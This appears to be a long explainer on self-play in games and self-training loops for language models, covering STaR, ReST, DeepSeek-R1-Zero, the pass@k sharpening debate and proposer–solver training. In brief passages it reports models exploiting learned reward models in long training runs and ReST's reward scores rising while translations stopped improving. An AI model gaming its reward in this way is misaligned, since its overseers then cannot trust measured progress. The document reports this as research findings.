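In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock can learn to beat itself by switching to paper, then to scissors, and then to rock again. Each version beats the last, but the program never gets any better. The stable solution is to play each option a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. When both players do this, they are at an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's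 gain is the other's loss, but real training runs are not guaranteed to do so.

Before the attacks on KataGo, some researchers had argued that cycles of this kind fade from games such as Go as players improve. The attacks produced a clear cycle in which amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. An Elo rating cannot represent a cycle because it gives each player a single number.

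StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies while seeing only part of the map, is full of strategies that counter one another. DeepMind's AlphaStar used a data loop to reach Grandmaster level, the highest human rank, in 2019. It first learned to imitate replays of human games, so it is a poor example of learning without human data. Instead of using plain self-play, DeepMind then trained it in a league that contained its past versions, so that it would not forget how to beat old strategies, and "exploiters", which were trained to find its weaknesses.

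Wang and colleagues suggest that such populations may be more robust than self-play, though they take more computation. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go tested a small version of this idea, and the attackers still found ways to win.

Diplomacy raises a different problem because its seven players compete for control of Europe, but a player who gets no cooperation usually does badly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, an agent that learned without human data and was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, a single agent trained on human data lost badly to six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average against six agents trained on human data.

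The two groups had settled on different equilibria, much as some countries drive on the left and others on the right. Both conventions are stable, but skill at one doesn't help where people follow the other. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this doesn't matter, because a strategy from any equilibrium guarantees the same minimum result against every opponent. With seven players, as in Diplomacy, that guarantee doesn't hold. DORA's training may have worked well by its own standard, but the rules of Diplomacy don't determine which conventions people follow, so more self-play could not be relied on to reveal them.

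Later researchers went back to human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that penalises an agent for straying from a model of human play. These agents predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and were much stronger players. Having many players does not always cause this problem, however, since self-play from scratch reached superhuman strength in six-player poker.

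### Four limits

Network capacity is the easiest limit to test, because a larger network can train on the same games. Wu built this test into KataGo's 19-day run, which started with a small network and moved to a larger one three times. Each larger network trained alongside the current one and replaced it once its error was as low.

Compute is the limit when strength is still rising but each gain takes more compute than the last. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points, the third such gain takes 100 times as much compute as the first. People usually stop paying for training before the loop stops working, so a published curve often ends because of the budget.

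Only comparison with a perfect player can confirm that a program has reached perfect play. Perfect players exist for Connect Four and for Hex on boards up to 9×9. For 9×9 Go, the large books of openings that KataGo has analysed are a partial substitute. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most of the lines rated as draws in earlier books are still rated as draws after deeper analysis, but some other ratings have changed a lot. In full-size Go, nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play.

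Positions that self-play never visits are the hardest limit to detect, because a weakness in them does not show in the rating curve when every opponent shares it. For DORA, these were the positions that arise among players with human habits. Running the same loop for longer may never reach such positions. KataGo had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days when Wang and colleagues found that it could not defend a ring of stones. The remedy is to bring in positions or opponents from outside. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* trained for several months on games that began from a wide range of positions taken from other datasets. It became much stronger on that board than the main networks, though specialising in one board size probably helped too.

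## How do STaR and ReST train a language model on its own answers?

In self-play, the result of each game provides a training signal. Solving a maths problem produces no win or loss, so researchers who wanted to train a language model on its own answers needed another way to judge them. The simplest was to use problems whose answers were already known. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which they believed was the first method that let a pretrained language model repeatedly improve itself in this way.

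### How STaR builds its training set

A rationale is the reasoning that a model writes between a question and its answer. STaR starts with a pretrained model, thousands of questions with known answers, and about ten questions for which someone has also written a rationale. Each round has four steps:

1. Place the worked examples in front of each question, so that the model writes a rationale before answering.
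2. Keep the rationale if it leads to the right answer.
3. On the questions it got wrong, give the model the right answer as a hint and ask again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in that answer, but remove the hint from the training example.
4. Train the original pretrained model on all these rationales, then use it for the next round.

One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include a fruit basket and a grocery cart. If the model picks the basket, it is given the correct answer, the cart, as a hint and can then reason backwards to a justification. Zelikman and colleagues added hints because the model otherwise learns nothing from the questions it fails, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones.

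Restarting from the original weights in step 4 limits overfitting. It also means that each model affects the next only through its rationales.

### Why filtering approximates a policy gradient

A policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust a model's weights to increase its expected reward. Let R be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. For a question x, the expected reward J is just the model's success rate, which is the sum of p(r, y|x) × R over every possible rationale r and answer y. Adjusting the weights changes only p, and calculus gives ∇p = p × ∇log p, where ∇ means the gradient. Therefore

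∇J = the average of R × ∇log p(r, y|x) over the model's own outputs

A wrong answer has R = 0, so its term drops out of the average. The term for a right answer is the same adjustment that ordinary training makes to raise the probability of an example text. Discarding the wrong answers and training on the right ones therefore moves the weights toward higher expected reward.

STaR follows this direction only roughly. The formula requires random samples, but STaR generates one output per question by choosing the most probable token at each step, which reduces noise but also variety. STaR also takes many training steps on each batch, although the formula is exact only while the outputs come from the current weights.

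The model already tends to produce the outputs it trains on, so training on them improves its performance on those same questions very little. Apart from what the hints contribute, most of the gain has to come from applying what worked on solved questions to unsolved ones.

### What GPT-J learned

Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. After 16 rounds, it added numbers of one to five digits with 89.5% accuracy. GPT-J reached 76.3% when it was trained on 10,000 sums that didn't show any working.

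Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in its prompt, and almost none of the longer ones. Without hints, it learned in stages, generally doing badly at sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Later rounds therefore produced data that the first model could hardly have produced. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and two-digit accuracy rose to 32% after a single round. When the training set later included longer sums, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen. But addition is an unusually favourable case, because one short procedure solves every sum and the worked examples spelled it out.

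The other two tests used ordinary language. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions with five options, and GSM8K has school maths problems that take two to eight steps.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, trained on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
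| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, trained on answers without reasoning | 73.0% | not reported |

The half-point gap to GPT-3 is too small to mean much on a test of 1,221 questions. GPT-3 also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so part of the loop's apparent benefit in this comparison comes from reasoning in words.

The filter on CommonsenseQA was quite weak, because a random guess is right a fifth of the time. If GPT-J guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, its initial score of 36.6% would mean that over 40% of the first round's correct answers were lucky guesses. The loop still nearly doubled the score. Zelikman and colleagues expect bad rationales to be a bigger problem on yes-or-no questions, where a random guess is right half the time.

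On GSM8K, the loop did little for a weak model. After 36 rounds without hints, GPT-J solved a quarter of the training problems but only a tenth of the test problems, so it had probably memorised some of what it solved. Ten more rounds with hints barely helped. The loop could not start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic, because a model must do better than chance in the first round.

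### ReST raises the bar in steps

STaR's filter needs a single right answer, which many tasks lack. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) instead used a reward model, a network that scores outputs in place of a human judge. They tested ReST on translation.

ReST has two nested steps. In the Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each sentence, and ReST adds these to the original human translations. In the Improve step, the reward model scores the whole collection, and the translation model trains on everything above a threshold. The Improve step then repeats on the same collection with a higher threshold, rising through 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Generating translations takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to train on each batch several times. Each higher threshold leaves better but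 fewer examples, so ReST continues from the previous model with smaller adjustments to avoid overfitting.

On German-to-English translation, a model trained only on human translations scored 70.9 out of 100 with the reward model. Adding its own unfiltered translations to the training data raised the score to 71.9. Four Improve steps on the same batch raised it to 77.8, so nearly all that gain came from filtering. A second Grow step and three more Improve steps raised the score to 83.1.

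Human raters did not confirm that last gain. They preferred every version of ReST to the model trained only on human translations, but they ranked the versions differently than the reward model did, and they rated the version with a single Grow step highest. The reward scores had kept rising after the translations stopped improving. Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model became less reliable as the translations became less like those it had learned to score.

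### ReST-EM and the limits of a fixed problem set

Singh and colleagues went back to tasks with a definite check and called their version ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting a model that involves something unobserved. Here the unobserved thing is which solutions would earn the reward. The goal is to maximise the logarithm of the success rate, but computing that exactly would require adding up every possible solution. Expectation-maximisation instead raises a lower bound on it in two alternating steps:

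- Generate (the E-step): form a new distribution over solutions, q(y|x), proportional to r(x, y) × p(y|x). In practice, sample from the model and keep what passes the check.
- Improve (the M-step): train the model to maximise the average of log p(y|x) over solutions drawn from q. In practice, imitate the solutions that passed.

Suppose a model writes one correct solution to a problem 6% of the time, another correct solution 4% of the time, and wrong solutions the other 90%. The E-step discards the wrong solutions, so the two correct ones get 60% and 40% of the probability. If the model learned that distribution perfectly in the M-step, it would solve the problem every time, and a second round would add nothing. Further rounds can help only because learning is imperfect and because training on some problems makes others solvable.

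In theory, the bound never falls from one step to the next, but this guarantee covers only the training problems.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023, on 7,500 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset and, separately, on 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every MATH problem or 64 to every APPS problem. The researchers kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set. Like STaR, ReST-EM retrained the original model every round. Continuing from the latest model, as ReST does, worked about equally well on APPS but transferred much less well to another programming test.

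More rounds helped on MATH, though most of the gain came in the first. The largest model, PaLM 2-L, scored 41% on test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, which has less than a third as many problems, test scores fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily on both datasets, which points to overfitting.

Singh and colleagues also compared three ordinary rounds on MATH with a single round that used three times as many solutions per problem. The three rounds reached 41.9% and the single round 40.3%, so the improved models seemed to produce slightly better data than extra sampling from the first model. But the gap is only 1.6 points, and each figure appears to come from one training run. In another experiment, doubling the number of training problems from 2,000 to 4,000 slightly lowered the score. They suspected random variation between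 runs, but repeating the runs to measure it would have cost too much.

Larger models gained a little more than smaller ones. On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.94 points for the small PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for PaLM 2-L, apparently measured from each model's starting point. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 points for a small coding model and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. Accuracy improved most on problems that the original model already solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

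Training on the models' own solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones, especially for PaLM 2-L. But the models' dataset had up to ten solutions per problem, while the human dataset had one. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on about 5,000 MATH problems with exactly one solution to each, using either only human-written solutions or only the model's, and training on the model's solutions still worked better. The researchers suggest that a model may learn more easily from text that resembles what it would write anyway.

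PaLM 2-S improved more from training on PaLM 2-L's solutions than on its own solutions, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

STaR and ReST-EM led to opposite advice on how to find solutions to hard problems. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied outputs made GPT-J worse, because it reached more right answers through bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues relied on varied sampling and rejected hints, because in their early tests hints also led to more right answers with bad reasoning. Both findings could be correct, since the models differed greatly in ability. Both loops check only the final result, so any technique that produces more right answers may also let through more bad reasoning.

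### Sampling in place of search

AlphaGo Zero's tree search compares moves at every turn and gives the network a separate target for each position, whereas sampling with a filter accepts or rejects each solution as a whole. If a correct solution contains unnecessary steps, training makes those steps more probable along with the rest.

Filtering also can't add solutions that the model did not write. Tree search can direct more computation to promising partial solutions, so some researchers have brought it back into the training loop. In *ReST-MCTS* (2024), tree search finds solutions with guidance from a second model that scores partial ones, and both models then train on the results. The method beat other forms of self-training, but the evidence comes from maths problems with known answers. *ReST-RL* (2025) describes a compromise for programming tasks that requires less computation. It restarts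 the model from promising partial solutions during training and uses tree search only when the trained model answers questions.

The supply of challenges matters more than the choice of operator. In self-play, the opponent improves with the player, so games stay close and the results stay informative. The MATH dataset has the same 7,500 problems in every round, and as the model improves, more of them become too easy to teach it anything. People must then find harder problems, unless a model can write them.

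The rules of Go also determine the winner of any new game, whereas each known answer or set of unit tests that people supply works for only one problem.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The next step was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is updated continually and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. An automatic check computes the rewards, without a person's judgement. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to reason almost entirely this way. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and went straight to reinforcement learning without first training on example solutions.

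For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program gave each one a reward for being correct, by comparing it with a known answer or running tests on its code, and another for using the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then scores each answer against the other 15:

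A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose one answer out of 16 is right. The right answer gets A ≈ 3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. Training makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less so, whereas STaR and ReST-EM discard the wrong ones. If 15 answers are right, each gets only about 0.26, so a rare success gets much more weight than a routine one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

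GRPO multiplies A by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, and training maximises the average of these products. Because the answers come from a slightly older version of the model, GRPO stops rewarding changes in this ratio beyond a set limit. A small penalty also helps keep the model close to a reference version, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest model every 400 steps.

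R1-Zero's training run generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, with 512 answers per step. It produced a fresh batch every 16 steps, or about 650 rounds of 8,192 answers, while ReST-EM ran up to three rounds of 240,000 solutions on MATH. R1-Zero went through its question set only 1.6 times, so it had less opportunity to overfit. The run cost about $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, not counting the much larger job of training the base model.

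On AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest level of MATH, it rose from about 55% to 90%. Some test questions may have leaked into the base model's training text, which runs to July 2024, because DeepSeek's filter could miss reworded copies. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after that date, while DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally trained model built on the same base, scored 43.2%.

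R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that developed without anyone teaching it, but at step 8,200 the designers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier training enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from, which is one reason to ask whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or brings out existing ones.

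### From R1-Zero to its successor

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in one answer and was poor at following instructions, so DeepSeek trained a successor, R1, partly on R1-Zero's output. DeepSeek kept a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained the base model on the result. After a round of reinforcement learning, it sampled new answers from the model and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples with correct answers. It then retrained the base model on these and about 200,000 examples of other tasks, before a final round of reinforcement learning. Sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and retraining the base model on them is essentially ReST-EM on a larger scale.

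| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first few thousand examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Fixing real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.2% | 39.6% | 49.2% |

The successor became much more useful, but it was hardly better at competition maths and was worse on the Chinese olympiad. DeepSeek was not trying to maximise maths scores at this stage, so the table doesn't rule out further gains from a second generation. Still, these results make R1 weak evidence that gains compound from one model to the next.

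Gains on software issues were modest because DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them. Checking a maths answer takes an instant, but testing a change to a large program takes long enough to slow down the whole training loop. For maths, DeepSeek used only problems with a definite final answer and left out proofs, which it had no dependable way to check.

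## Do these loops add new abilities or sharpen old ones?

R1-Zero became far better at competition maths during training, and two hypotheses could explain the improvement. According to the sharpening hypothesis, the base model could already write the correct solutions but rarely did, and training made them more likely. According to the discovery hypothesis, training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The difference matters for self-generated data because sharpening has a limit. Once a model reliably gives the best answers it was already capable of, a successor can learn little more from its outputs.

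A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in principle it could produce any solution. Researchers therefore test whether it produces a correct one within a practical number of attempts. They compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training, with k in the hundreds.

### Reliability and coverage

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Training turns it into a model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 80% on both measures. The trained model has the higher pass@k until k reaches 161, when the base model overtakes it.

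Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large k measures coverage, the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants an answer. But it never produces a correct solution to a fifth of the problems, so a loop that continues from it can't learn from them.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to versions of the same models trained on verifiable rewards. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on two sets of competition problems and mostly 128 on the other benchmarks. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after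 tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and visual mathematics gave similar results.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems with repeated sampling. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training methods do not produce fundamentally new reasoning.

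They also ran their own training on 2,000 competition-level problems, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 821 new problems of the same kind:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
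| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model gained 15 points of reliability on new problems and lost less than one point of coverage. In the next 300, it gained 3 points of reliability and lost more than 4 of coverage. By then it was probably overfitting, since its accuracy was far higher on the training problems than on new ones. If every step used a full batch, the model trained on each of its 2,000 problems about 29 times, far more often than R1-Zero did on its own problems.

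The loss of coverage was also less universal than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms. Three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the 821 new problems, and all six did on an easier benchmark, though by about a point at most.

By comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat its base model at every value of k. Pass@k can therefore detect an increase in coverage when a model learns from a stronger teacher, which makes the lack of an increase after reinforcement learning more informative.

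### The sharpening theory

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a theoretical account of sharpening. They explain how a model can improve by training on its own outputs without outside feedback, even though this cannot create information that the model does not already contain. Their explanation is that models are often better at judging answers than at writing them. A model can write many answers, pick the one it rates highest and then train to give answers like that on the first try. Training moves probability onto answers that the model could previously find only with a lot of sampling, so the model searches once, during training, instead of for every question.

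Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads its other attempts over dozens of different answers. Among 64 attempts, that answer will almost always be the most common. After training on it, the model can give the same answer in one attempt instead of 64. But the model has learned nothing new about the question, and if the answer is wrong, it will now give that wrong answer reliably.

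This argument does not set the same limit on loops with an outside verifier. When a program checks 16 attempts against a known answer, it adds information that the model may not have had, just as the rules of Go do at the end of each game. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether such loops only sharpen old abilities, and Yue and colleagues suggest why this might still be the case for language models. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a model that started from random weights would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this problem, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it has already learned, because attempts that stray far from that are usually nonsense.

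### Lucky answers and combined skills

Checking only final answers may overstate the base models' ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems that the base model couldn't easily guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but they show no sign that luck helped the base models more than the trained ones. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess will almost never pass every unit test.

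A better reply to the sharpening hypothesis is that sharpened skills can combine into a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,100 attempts, so its pass@256 is 8%. If training on easier problems sharpens each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. STaR's addition experiment followed a similar pattern, with GPT-J learning to do progressively longer sums.

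### Longer training and rarer skills

Yue and colleagues stopped their longest run at 450 steps. In the ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for thousands of steps and reported that this expanded the range of problems it could solve.

In *Scaling Up RL*, a separate Nvidia report, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe how much intervention such training needs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems in five areas for about 16,000 GPU-hours, in eight successive runs. Like DeepSeek, they penalised the model for straying from a reference version, which they replaced when scores fell or stopped rising. They report average gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, and the model often made no real progress on the harder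 types of puzzle. The report gives no pass@k at large k, so it does not show whether coverage grew. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so it was not an ordinary base model.

ProRL eventually levelled off too. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took a version that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and continued its training in two ways. With 16 attempts per problem, as before, its maths score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 in 134 hours. With 512 attempts, its maths score reached 63.0 in 174 hours, and its coding score rose from 52.0 to 54.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration rather than a fundamental limit. They may be right, but the gain was small. With equal computing time, 512 attempts gave an average advantage of a third of a percentage point.

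The most informative recent evidence is from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps, about two passes through the set. Training still most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics, so heavy repetition of a small problem set can't be the only cause of that pattern. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set also reversed the direction of the change in the model's coverage on a programming benchmark.

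Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies in the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. This doesn't prove that the strategy was new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses in 2% of its answers would be missing from a sample of 16 about 72% of the time.

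Training can widen coverage without creating any new strategy. Suppose the base model uses the right strategy for some problem with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It has about a 10% chance of using that strategy at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training on other problems makes the strategy 50 times as likely, the chance rises above 99%. Training can also reduce coverage if it favours strategies that don't work on a problem and suppresses the one that does.

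The original choice between sharpening and discovery therefore seems too stark. If a useful strategy goes from appearing in one in 10,000 attempts to one in 200, the next round has data that it would otherwise almost never have had, whether or not we call the strategy new.

### Self-improvement reversal

Pass@1 can rise while a model gets worse in other ways. Wu and colleagues (2024; not the Wu who developed KataGo) called this "self-improvement reversal". According to Lin's summary of their work in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), repeated rounds of training raised pass@1 but made outputs less varied and hurt results on out-of-distribution problems (those unlike the training set). The models also improved mainly on easier problems.

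One cause is that probabilities must add up to 1, so when training makes a sampled solution more likely, it can take probability away from correct solutions that were not sampled. A solution with a 1% chance is missing from 16 attempts 85% of the time, but from 512 attempts only 0.6% of the time. BroRL uses larger samples for this reason. In a simplified simulation by Liu and colleagues, small samples caused some correct choices to lose probability, and very large samples prevented this.

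If a model loses enough variety, its attempts become so alike that it stops finding new solutions, a problem called entropy collapse. *Scaling Up RL* used several remedies, including the penalty for straying from a reference model and a rule that let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. But the loss of variety only partly explains the lower coverage. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's outputs as random as its base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's.

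Pass@1 sometimes falls too. In one of Lin's runs, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on programming problems rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. This was a single run with a simple algorithm, and Lin's preprint still has placeholder citations, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Accuracy also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds. GRPO gave better final results, but accuracy still dropped by about 17 points between each run's peak and its end.

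Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, saw a slower decline in R-Zero, a loop that also writes its own problems. Its accuracy peaked in round 4 of 15. To measure how much new material each round contained, they trained a small language model on the previous round's data and tested how well it predicted the next. By round 3, the new data were no harder to predict than the old. Common measures of variety did not signal the coming decline.

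### Where the training curves level off

Reinforcement learning does not have to end in collapse. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with training compute. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the average success rate on held-out problems after compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 61%, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. It reaches about 41% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 8,000 and 59% after 32,000. The first fourfold increase in compute adds 12 points, and the second adds 6.

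Khatri and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The run lasted 7,400 steps and remained stable.

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of training problems and one training recipe. Changing the loss function, batch size or numerical precision could move it. The software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which distorted the updates. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. More precise arithmetic cannot add knowledge to a base model, so the lower ceiling must have been caused by a fault in the training, not by the limit of what the model could do.

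Model size matters even more, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Other choices, such as the length penalty and the order of the problems, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a well-chosen order can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The two claims are compatible because Khatri and colleagues measured average success, not coverage.

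For the same reason, their ceilings do not settle the pass@k dispute. A run can stop becoming more reliable long before it reliably solves every problem the base model can sometimes solve. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, every algorithm's pass@1 after training was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, which left much room for improvement through sharpening alone.

An S-shaped formula also has a built-in ceiling, so fitting one always produces a value for that ceiling, A. Correctly predicting the second half of a run is good evidence for the curve over that range, but weak evidence for where it levels off. Cheng and colleagues derived both an S-shaped curve and a log-linear one, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. They found that how reliably the fitted curves predicted results depended on the training problems and the test.

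### Small open models and frontier runs

For open models with roughly 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, most of the gain from short reinforcement-learning runs in mathematics looks like sharpening. Coverage often falls by a few points, and longer training can lower it further. BoxNet is a clear exception. Training seems most likely to widen coverage on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds, which are the tasks that matter most for a loop meant to go beyond existing data. Sharpening should also dominate in small models, since they start with few good solutions to rare problems.

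The effect of the largest runs is much less clear. The companies with the strongest proprietary models don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't compare pass@k before and after training. These companies also use far more reinforcement learning than the academic experiments did. Khatri and colleagues estimate that even R1-Zero's long run used only 3.75% as much compute as the model's pretraining, and they cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. More training could narrow coverage further, as it did in the 450-step run, or it could make more rare strategies common enough to learn from. Experiments on small models don't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

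Newer training also lets models use tools and respond to feedback over many steps, which Yue and colleagues suggest as a way past the base model's limits. Results from a program or an experiment can lead a model to try things it would almost never have tried unprompted. Yue and colleagues tested only single answers to fixed problems, so their results are weak evidence about this kind of loop.

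## Can a model also write the problems it learns from?

R1-Zero learned from problems that people had collected. In proposer–solver training, a model also writes the problems, so they can get harder as it improves. The proposer writes problems, the solver attempts them, and training updates both roles, which may be two networks or one network with two prompts.

Designers reward a proposer for writing problems that the solver gets right some of the time. If it earned its reward by defeating the solver, as an opponent in Go does, it could always win by writing impossible problems.

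### Why middling difficulty

Under GRPO, the training method behind R1-Zero, a problem gives the strongest training signal when the solver gets it right half the time. GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the solver gets a share p of its attempts right, the average absolute value of these scores is 2√(p(1 − p)). That is 1 when half the attempts succeed, about 0.48 when one in 16 does, and 0 when all or none do.

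Designers differ on which level of difficulty to reward most. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, or nothing if p is 0 or 1. Over eight attempts, a problem solved four times earns 0.5 and a problem solved once earns 0.875, so the proposer does best by writing problems that the solver can only just solve. R-Zero (2025) uses a reward that peaks when p is one half. Both formulas depend only on the solver's attempts. A problem can have the right difficulty and still teach nothing useful, and several of these loops have failed for that reason.

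### Programs as problems

Absolute Zero avoids one of the hardest parts of writing a problem, which is knowing the right answer. Each problem is built from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. There are three kinds:

- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that makes the program give the stated output.
- Induction: write the program, given a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs. The other half tests the answer.

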